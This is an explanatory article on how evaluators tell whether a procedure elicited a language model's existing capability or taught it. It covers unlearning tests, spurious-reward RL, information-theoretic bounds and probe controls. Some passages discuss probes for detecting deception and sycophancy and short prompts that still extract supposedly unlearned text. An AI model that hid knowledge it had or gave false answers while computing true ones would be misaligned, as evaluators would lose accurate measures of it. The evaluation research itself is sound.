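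When unlearning could change the whole model, two of the three methods left less than 35% of the original accuracy on the invented birthdays. Guessing alone would leave about 25% if the original model knew nearly all of them, so these methods had removed most of the information. The same methods had failed on facts from the model's original training. Developers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works.

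The design can miss knowledge that is still there. If each fact were suppressed separately, retraining a model on 628 of them might not restore the others. A low score after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a high score is that it remains. The design also does not work for most skills. If a developer removes a model's ability to program, for example, an evaluator cannot easily find a set of programming problems to retrain on that teaches nothing useful for the problems in the test.

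### Prompts that learn the answers

Even facts about different people and places can be easier to infer from one another than they seem. Researchers found this by training prompts while leaving the model unchanged. A trained prompt can be a series of vectors instead of words. These vectors are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they represented words, and training adjusts the numbers to make the right answers more likely.

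*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) compared handwritten and trained prompts on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT got 31.1% of a set of facts right with handwritten prompts, such as "Dante was born in" followed by a blank, and 48.6% with prompts that used vectors trained on up to 800 other facts of each kind. None of the test facts were in the training data, so the trained prompts seemed to have uncovered more of BERT's knowledge.

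But the training facts contained patterns. On questions about which continent a place is in, the answer was Antarctica 72% of the time. Any organisation with "football" in its name was probably a member of FIFA. A simple program that counted which words went with which answers, with no other information about the world, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

Zhong and colleagues then trained prompts for a copy of BERT with random parameters. This control model had learned nothing, so all its correct answers had to come from the prompt's training. It got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT on the same facts (a slightly different selection from the one above). A model with no knowledge could therefore achieve a large part of the trained prompt's score.

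However, subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the amount BERT knew, because BERT may also have known some of the facts that the prompt could predict. A random model is also harder to train a prompt for, so testing with one can understate what the prompt learns. For example, AutoPrompt, an older method that searches for real words, got nothing right with the random model, but with the real BERT it found prompts that produced the most common answer over 95% of the time for six kinds of fact. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem, in which methods were much worse at learning arbitrary labels from a random model than from a trained one.

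Zhong and colleagues therefore also sorted the test facts. They called a fact easy if the word-counting program could predict it, or if a version of BERT with random parameters or random word representations could predict it after training on the other facts. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
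| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Trained words (AutoPrompt) | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Almost all of AutoPrompt's gain over handwritten prompts was on easy facts. The trained vectors also gained 8.7 points on the other facts. This is better evidence that they brought out knowledge BERT already had, though subtler patterns could still explain some of the gain.

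Even a one-word change to a prompt can carry information from the training facts. In one case, a search method added "a" to the end of "has the position of". BERT then answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a control for reinforcement learning similar to the placebo in a drug trial, which lets researchers subtract any improvement that would have happened without the drug. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the MATH-500 problem set.

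Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Training only on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarding only that wrong answer, still raised the score by 24.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have supplied the answers.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a detail of the training method. To keep each step small, the method limits how far a word's probability can move, say to 20% above its starting value. A word with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%, but a word with a probability of 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%. Over many random rewards, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

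Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code as part of its working, although it could not run it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without it. At those rates, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points to the score, so the switch to code cannot explain the whole gain.

Some of the gain may not have needed training. The same researchers' post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one solved problem in the prompt raised the score from 51% to 75.4%, though reinforcement learning on that problem raised it more. About a fifth of the model's original answers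 ended in repetition, which could stop it from stating a final answer, so its low starting score was partly a failure of elicitation.

Another possibility is that the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, when models were given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a set of problems that could not have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

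Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this explanation. On a 2025 mathematics contest written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But memorisation probably doesn't explain everything either. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, conclude that spurious rewards can help even when the test has not leaked. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never used code.

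The causes are still in dispute, but a control run with spurious rewards is clearly necessary. Without it, researchers would have credited the correct rewards with all 29.1 points. The control also has to use the same model as the run with correct rewards, because most Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with spurious rewards.

### What the base model could already reach

Training with correct rewards did improve results on new problems, but it may not have taught the model a new capability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model got many attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

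The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt. Training makes it solve half of the problems every time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50% and the original solves 1% on average. With 128 attempts, the trained model still solves 50%, while the original solves about 72% at least once. Training has made the model far more reliable on half the problems but has not enabled it to solve any that the original could not.

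Because the test allowed retries, the original models could have reached correct answers by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid working. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The original models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, so they could already have produced them.

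By contrast, a small model trained on solutions written by a stronger one beat the original small model however many attempts both had. This looks like teaching, because the solutions brought in methods from outside the small model.

Whether a model that needs 128 attempts has the capability in any useful sense depends, as with other retries, on whether something can pick out the successful attempt. A more serious concern is that the experiments used models of modest size and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model past its starting point, and suggest that better exploration or interaction with an environment might do it. Their results are not evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading models of 2026.

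Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to settle such disputes by looking at the original model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited attempts, search and training. They classify training as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent and as creation if it adds behaviours to the set, whether the training uses examples or rewards.

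They explain the difference with a standard result. Much reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers but penalises it for moving too far from the original. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model originally had a 0.1% chance of being right, it now has a 96% chance. If the chance was one in a billion, it is now about 0.002%. In practice the training would do even less for the second model, because it would almost never produce a right answer to reward.

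Anyone who had sampled the original model a few thousand times would have seen it succeed, so a jump from 0.1% to 96% doesn't show that training created a new capability. Li and Liu distinguish this case from tasks that need a long chain of unlikely steps, where even many ordinary attempts will fail. A system that saves promising partial solutions, rewards useful steps or lets the model use tools may succeed. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities in this way, and credit the search and the new information along with the rewards. If the original model has no chance of producing the behaviour, there are no successes to reward, and the capability has to come from new data or a different model.

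The paper makes its argument without experiments and offers no single way to measure accessible support. Whether a behaviour is within reach depends on the budget, so anyone claiming that training only elicited a capability should state how many attempts the original model had and how the evaluator recognised a success.

Whether the original model can produce the right answer in many attempts is also a poor test of factual knowledge. A model that has no idea when a 20th-century event took place can guess every year of the century in 100 attempts, and one of those guesses will be right. If training then rewards only that year, the model will learn the date from the reward. Blind guessing almost never produces a long proof or a working program, so a single success by the original model is good evidence that it already had the ability. To find out whether fine-tuning revealed a model's knowledge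 of dates and names or taught it, an evaluator needs to test the model on facts that the training didn't cover.

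## Measuring in bits how much the procedure added

Evaluators can also find out where answers came from by measuring the information in the procedure. If the procedure contained less information than the answers it obtained, it cannot have supplied all of them. The rest came from the model or from luck, and evaluators can calculate how much to expect from luck.

### Counting choices

Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so the answers to 100 four-option questions hold at most 200 bits. They hold fewer if the answer key has a pattern, such as more Cs than As.

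An evaluator's choices also contain information. If an evaluator tries 1,024 prompts and uses the answer key to keep the best one, that choice supplies at most 10 bits for the whole test, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the evaluator instead lets the model attempt every question 1,024 times and keeps the right attempt, the choice can supply up to 10 bits per question. On a test with four options per question, two bits per question are enough to specify every correct answer.

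Comparing 10 bits with 200 gives the model slightly too much credit, because guessing alone gets about 25 of the 100 questions right. A more exact rule uses the probability of reaching a score by guessing. A procedure with b bits of choice has 2^b possible settings, so if the model is guessing, the chance that at least one setting reaches a given score is at most 2^b times the chance that a single setting, fixed in advance, reaches it.

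A guesser has less than a one in seven trillion chance of getting 60 or more right. Keeping the best of 1,024 prompts raises this to about one in seven billion at most, so guessing and selection together can't explain a score of 60. They could explain it if the evaluator had about 43 bits of choice, far fewer than 200.

For long answers, 10 bits per question may be very little. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct proof, 1,024 attempts raise its chance to about one in a million. The 10 bits are also a maximum. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a formula for how far keeping the best of n attempts shifts a model's output on average:

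log n − (n − 1)/n.

For 1,024 attempts, the formula gives 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits. The true shift can level off well below the formula's value. On a four-option question, for example, selection can raise a guesser's chance of being right from 25% to almost 100%, a shift of two bits, and further attempts add nothing.

### The shortest program for a task

Prompts, training examples and trained parameters are hard to compare directly. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare them by treating each as part of a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

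They define the *complexity* of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length of any program P that scores at least δ on T.

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them in its length. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

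A program that solves school mathematics problems without a language model would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. A program that can use a good model might only need to load the model and show it a few examples.

The researchers built such programs in several ways. Some put examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples, and others stored extra parameters trained beforehand. The researchers used the model itself to compress the examples. A word the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a word with a 50% probability takes one bit and a word with a 1-in-1,024 probability takes ten.

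On GSM8K, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any added examples or training. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

That many bits might have been enough to store the test answers. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, and 72.2% of them is about 952. If each answer were one of 100 equally likely numbers, storing one would take about 6.6 bits, and storing 952 would take about 6,300. But the model could already solve some of the problems. If it started at 29.6%, the program would have to supply only about 560 more answers, or 3,700 bits, which would fit.

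The contents of the program rule this out. Most of it is a Python script, which takes 3,704 bits if the program puts examples in the prompt and 2,832 if it trains the model on them. That leaves at most 1,526 bits for data, enough for about 230 such answers, and the data came from training problems rather than the test. OLMo3-32B must therefore have supplied most of what was needed to answer correctly. The bit count does not show whether the model solved the problems or had memorised them.

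Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a control model, a copy of OLMo3-7B with random parameters. Even with their largest programs, it scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the real model. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as "do not use commas", the random copy reached 26.6% and the real model 68.5%. A model can avoid commas by accident, so some of the real model's IFEval score is not evidence that it can follow instructions.

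### Why the figures are upper bounds

No general method can find the shortest program for every task. Researchers can only find a program that works and report its length, and somebody may later find a shorter one. The 4,358 bits are therefore an upper bound on the task's complexity given OLMo3-32B.

An upper bound can show that a procedure needed to add little, but not that it had to add a lot. If the shortest known program for a task takes a gigabyte, the model may lack the capability, or researchers may not have found the right prompt.

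The complexity without the model is even harder to estimate, because it requires finding the shortest program that does the task from scratch. Researchers therefore can't measure the difference, I, either. It is at least zero, because a program can ignore the model, and it can't be much more than the length of the model's shortest description, because a program could include the whole model. For a model with billions of parameters, that range is too wide to be useful.

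The number of bits needed also depends heavily on the required score. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last six points took roughly 275 times as many bits as the first 72.2%. This helps reconcile the result with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that models keep improving over thousands of examples, because a short program can produce most of the improvement even if the rest needs far more information.

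The count also depends on what is treated as part of the model and what as part of the procedure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count the Python libraries that their programs use or the training that developers have already given a model. The developers' post-training of the small model SmolLM3 raised its best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits then brought little further benefit. But that post-training had included material from the GSM8K training set, so the model already contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have had to supply.

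### Thirteen parameters

It is easy to put an upper limit on the information in trained parameters, because they cannot hold more than their file size. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers that adjust the existing parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each number takes 16 bits, so the update takes 208 bits. It raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%.

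Training gave the model 90,000 yes-or-no rewards, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times. That is far more than 208 bits of feedback, but anything the model kept from it had to fit into the 13 numbers, which hold only 208 bits. The improvement of 15 percentage points amounts to about 200 more correct test answers. Storing those answers would take roughly 1,300 bits, at 6.6 bits each, so the update cannot have stored them.

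Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. The starting score in another set of their results partly supports this. The same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after they trained 13 parameters on harder problems. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect how the first test elicited and graded answers.

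The result also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same number of parameters on written solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83%. They argue that a written solution makes the model learn every word, including many that don't matter, whereas rewards single out what makes an answer correct. An evaluator who tried only written solutions would have greatly overestimated the information needed to reach 91%.

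### How much a model absorbs from its training

The length of a training set overstates how much a model learns from it, because some examples repeat what the model already knows and others contain nothing that helps with new questions. Donoway and colleagues propose *excess description length* (EDL) to count only the information that improves predictions on new questions.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same starting model, training questions and training method, but only Alice has the answers, or labels. She sends Bob the first label, using the model's predictions to compress it, and both train their models on it. She then uses the improved model to compress the second label, and so on. The number of bits she needs to send each label is the model's *loss* on it, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label before training on it. The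 total for all the labels is the *minimum description length*, or MDL.

Even after training, the model may not predict new labels perfectly. If its average loss on a held-out test is L, then n new labels would still cost n × L bits. The rest of what Alice sent is the part that the model absorbed:

EDL = MDL − n × L.

For example, suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, so its loss is 2 bits per label. Over 20 training examples, the loss falls steadily to 0.2 bits, which is also the final test loss. The excess loss falls from 1.8 bits to zero and averages 0.9, so the model absorbs about 18 bits. If the same fall takes 1,000 examples, the model absorbs about 900 bits. The table also shows what happens if the slower training stops after 20 examples, and if the labels are coin flips.

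| Training run | Examples | MDL (bits) | n × final test loss (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learning | 20 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| Slow learning | 1,000 | 1,100 | 200 | 900 |
| Slow learning, stopped early | 20 | 39.6 | 39.3 | 0.4 |
| Coin-flip labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

One of several toy cases in Donoway and colleagues' paper uses random labels. A model might memorise 1,000 labels set by coin flips, but that would not help it predict new ones, so the EDL is zero. In experiments on real models, they found that shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, so shuffling is a useful check on the measurement.

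In another of the paper's toy cases, a model already has 100 rules, and one training example shows it which to apply. If each rule gives a different answer to the example's question, the label supplies 6.6 bits, and the model then gets every new question right. Teaching a model with none of the rules to answer 1,000 such questions, one answer at a time, could take 6,600 bits.

Donoway and colleagues also say that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives "yes", a "yes" takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule. But that happens only once in 1,024 times, and on average a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit. The evaluator may provide more by choosing a revealing question or putting a hint in it. EDL doesn't count this information, because Bob has the questions from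 the start.

Learning the format can also distort the measurement. Suppose a model needs 20 examples to learn to begin its replies with "The answer is", and this saves 2 bits per reply by the end. It also needs 1,000 examples to learn the task, as in the slow run above. After 20 examples it has absorbed about 20 bits about the format and 0.4 about the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, so that the format doesn't count.

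### Why a small EDL does not prove prior knowledge

An evaluator has to consider the EDL together with the improvement in the score. Figures of 18 and 900 bits don't by themselves show that the first procedure revealed a capability and the second taught one. The lowest figure for any real learning in the table, 0.4 bits, comes from teaching that had barely begun, in a run where the loss fell only from 2 bits to 1.96.

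A small EDL with a large improvement doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, because some new things take very little information to teach. No model can already know an eight-digit code that an evaluator has just invented, but teaching it takes fewer than 27 bits. A simple new rule might take only 18 bits.

Donoway and colleagues propose tracking how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They expect it to fall steadily when training elicits an existing capability, and to rise at first when training teaches a new one, because the model has to learn several parts before it can combine them. They report this pattern in several models. They also report that teaching a skill beforehand made later training on a related task look like elicitation.

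This pattern is useful evidence, but it partly reflects how fast a model learns. In the fast run above, the EDL per example rises until the 20th example and then falls. An evaluator who starts with 50 examples will see only the fall, whether the model already had the capability or quickly learned a simple new one.

EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made the fast run take 200 examples instead of 20, the EDL would be 180 bits instead of 18, even though the model started with the same knowledge and finished with the same test loss. EDL comparisons therefore need to use the same training method for every run. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL measures improvement in prediction rather than knowledge.

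### Prompts shorter than the text they draw out

Counting tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, can also show that a model has memorised a passage. Repeating a paragraph from the prompt isn't evidence of memorisation, because the prompt supplied every word. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a text as memorised only if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. The paper divides the text's length in tokens by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, so a memorised text has a ratio above 1.

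The prompt doesn't have to make sense. A program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the text more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it tries again with five more.

Since a program can tune a prompt to produce almost anything, Schwarzschild and colleagues needed controls. They tried 100 random strings and a set of sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. The program found no prompt shorter than the text for any of them. With Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, it found one for almost half of the famous quotations they tested.

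The news sentences are an especially important control because tokens can carry different numbers of bits. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a freely chosen token can carry up to 15.6 bits, while a predictable word in an English sentence may carry only two or three. A ten-token prompt could therefore contain more information than a 20-token sentence. If the program could exploit this difference, it should have found short prompts for the news sentences as well.

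This test can find text that a model no longer produces when asked. The researchers trained the model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make it unlearn some of the answers. After 16 unlearning steps, the model gave none of those answers exactly when asked, but short prompts still drew out a considerable share of them.

Failing to find a short prompt is weaker evidence, because one may still exist. Finding one doesn't always show memorisation, either. "Count from 1 to 1000" is much shorter than the text it produces, but a model can follow the instruction without having memorised the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this exception and intend the test mainly for creative works, which a model cannot work out from a rule.

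### How much an adapter can hold

Evaluators often fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, while leaving the original ones unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information LoRA adapters can store by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so held 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if the model with its adapter could encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have memorised some of it.

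The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained a whole small model. An ordinary adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model might have 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, thousands of times more than the answers to GSM8K take up. The size of such an adapter therefore can't show that the answers came from the model, although the size of a 13-parameter update can.

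These capacities are lower bounds, because longer training kept increasing them. To show that an adapter could not have stored the answers, an evaluator needs an upper bound, such as the 16 bits each parameter takes up in the file.

Donoway and colleagues found that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning once they have to absorb more than a certain number of bits per parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when training revealed a capability and over 1 bit when it taught one. If adapters can store 2 bits per parameter, the ones trained to reveal a capability were far from full at their threshold, so limited storage probably does not explain it. Donoway and colleagues say the reason for these thresholds is an open question.

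The training method affects how much of its capacity an adapter uses. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 addition problems, once with written answers and once with rewards for correct attempts. Both methods raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94%. After subtracting the estimate for control adapters on the same problems, they estimated that the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples when trained with written answers and 57 when trained with rewards.

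The difference was larger for information the model could not have had before training. The researchers planted secret codes in another training set. Training on written answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit ones, while training with rewards stored none of either. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training data, the model gave it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, so few attempts were rewarded. Rewards may therefore be a safer way to elicit facts without teaching them, at least when the model rarely guesses the answer, but longer training or more lucky guesses could teach the codes too.

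### Short hints that decide the answer

A hint's length in bits does not show how much difference it makes. "Find a counterexample" supplies at most one bit more than "prove or disprove this", because it also reveals that the claim is false. That bit is the whole answer if the question is whether the claim is true, but only a small part of it if the task is to find the counterexample.

A hint can be decisive without adding any information in the strict sense. A number determines its prime factors, so someone with unlimited time could work them out from the number alone. But finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits may be impractical, while checking a factor takes one division. A model that receives one of the factors and completes the factorisation has shown only that it can divide. The evaluator therefore also has to test the model without the hint, however few bits the hint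 contains.

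## Probes that learn the answer themselves

An evaluator can also use a probe to read a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. This can help because a model that gives a false answer may still have computed the true one. But a probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn things from its training labels that the model doesn't know.

### How a probe works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell true statements about cities from false ones. The evaluator collects a few thousand statements, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Spain", and labels each one true or false. The model processes each statement, and the evaluator records its activations at one layer, often at the last word. This gives a list of numbers, h, for every statement. A linear probe then computes

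p = σ(w·h + b),

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A simpler probe, one of several that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes for detecting deception, takes its weights directly from the average activations of the two classes:

w = μ(deceptive) − μ(truthful).

Finally, the evaluator tests the probe on held-out statements. Researchers often report its AUROC, the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

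A high probe score shows that the activations and the labels together were enough to separate true statements from false ones. The model may have represented which statements were true. But the probe may also have learned the task from its labels, picked up on wording that differs between true and false statements, or detected something that usually goes with truth, such as whether most people believe the statement.

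### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is

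selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

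Switching from the linear probe to one with 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe could have reached its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorising them, though its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

The last row shows a control model, in which Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's representations of single words but put untrained layers on top, which had learned nothing about how words work in context. The probe still got 96.3%, almost as high as with ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must nevertheless have relied more on what ELMo had learned from context when it used the second layer, because individual words were much harder to identify from that layer. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and makes the second layer seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

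Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the activations affect how easy the random tags are to learn. *Probing via Prompting* found that selectivity ranked its methods in the opposite order to a comparison with random models, and so questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured bits instead of accuracy. They asked how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. One of their two methods counts the probe as part of the message:

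total bits = bits to describe the probe + the sum of −log₂ p(correct label).

The other method measures description length, using the scheme that Donoway and colleagues illustrate with Alice and Bob. A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising thousands of random tags, but it then needs a long description. With ELMo's single-word representations, for instance, a probe got 96.3% of the random tags right and 93.7% of the real ones, but the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten versions of the probe tested, but the real tags took fewer bits for all ten.

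The bit count also distinguished trained from untrained networks, but by a smaller margin. In another part-of-speech test, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy with 209 kilobits on ELMo's first layer, compared with 95.7% and 273 kilobits on the untrained version of that layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a standard check, and recent probes often pass some version of it. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models, including Qwen3.5-27B, to sort the evidence in a prompt into three classes. The probes were right 69–91% of the time with real labels and about 33% of the time, which is chance, with shuffled labels.

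Shuffling the labels among the examples is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. Their random tags followed a rule that a probe could memorise and apply to new sentences, because the same words came up again. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so any probe should score at chance on new examples, even one that responds only to wording.

A good control keeps the shortcut a probe might be using and removes any other relationship between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. On average,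 the real probes' AUROC was still higher than the controls' by 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Not every recent result holds up when compared with a random-label control. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, in a task about the colours of objects, a probe on a Llama model had the right answer among its top ten 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% with random labels. There were only about eight colours, so the probe could do well by favouring common answers. Without the control, the researchers would have wrongly reported success for all six models they tested.

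### What the text gives away

Random labels cannot expose a probe that reads the wording, because the wording is no help in predicting them. For that, an evaluator needs a classifier that sees the text but not the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe only with

added score = probe's best score − strongest baseline,

where the baselines include always choosing the more common label and a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the question.

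Some current probes add little to what a classifier can learn from the text alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophantic answers. For Gemma 3 12B, a word-based classifier given only the answers reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97. Activations added only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probe did significantly better than a word-based classifier on new datasets.

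A word-based classifier is also a weak proxy for everything a probe could extract from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input. Given the statement "22 + 59 = 81", a large enough probe could do the addition itself. The risk is greater with verbalizers, because the reader is a whole language model. But the truth of "Lyon is in France" can't be computed from the words alone. A probe can't learn the answers from its labels either if the test statements are about facts that nobody could infer from the training statements, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments on unlearning.

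### Training a probe without labels

Labels also have to come from people, who can't label questions they can't answer, and a probe trained on their mistakes may learn to repeat them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses no labels in training.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers wrote one version that ended in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ended in "No" (x⁻). They recorded the activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to minimise the average of

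[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from giving both versions 50%. A probe that gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 20% has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives them 100% and 0% has a loss of zero.

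The formula doesn't include the right answers, so the researchers seemed to have no way of supplying them. The researchers expected few features of a text other than its truth to have this consistency. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model's activations did not fall.

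CCS divides questions into two groups without indicating which group means "yes", and Burns and colleagues used the answer key to pick the reading that scored better. They supplied only one bit of information this way, but it can matter. A probe with random weights might happen to separate the groups well but with the answers reversed, scoring 20%, and choosing the other reading would raise its score to 80%.

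A larger problem is that truth is far from the only feature that satisfies the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions does so perfectly. Take h(q) = 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

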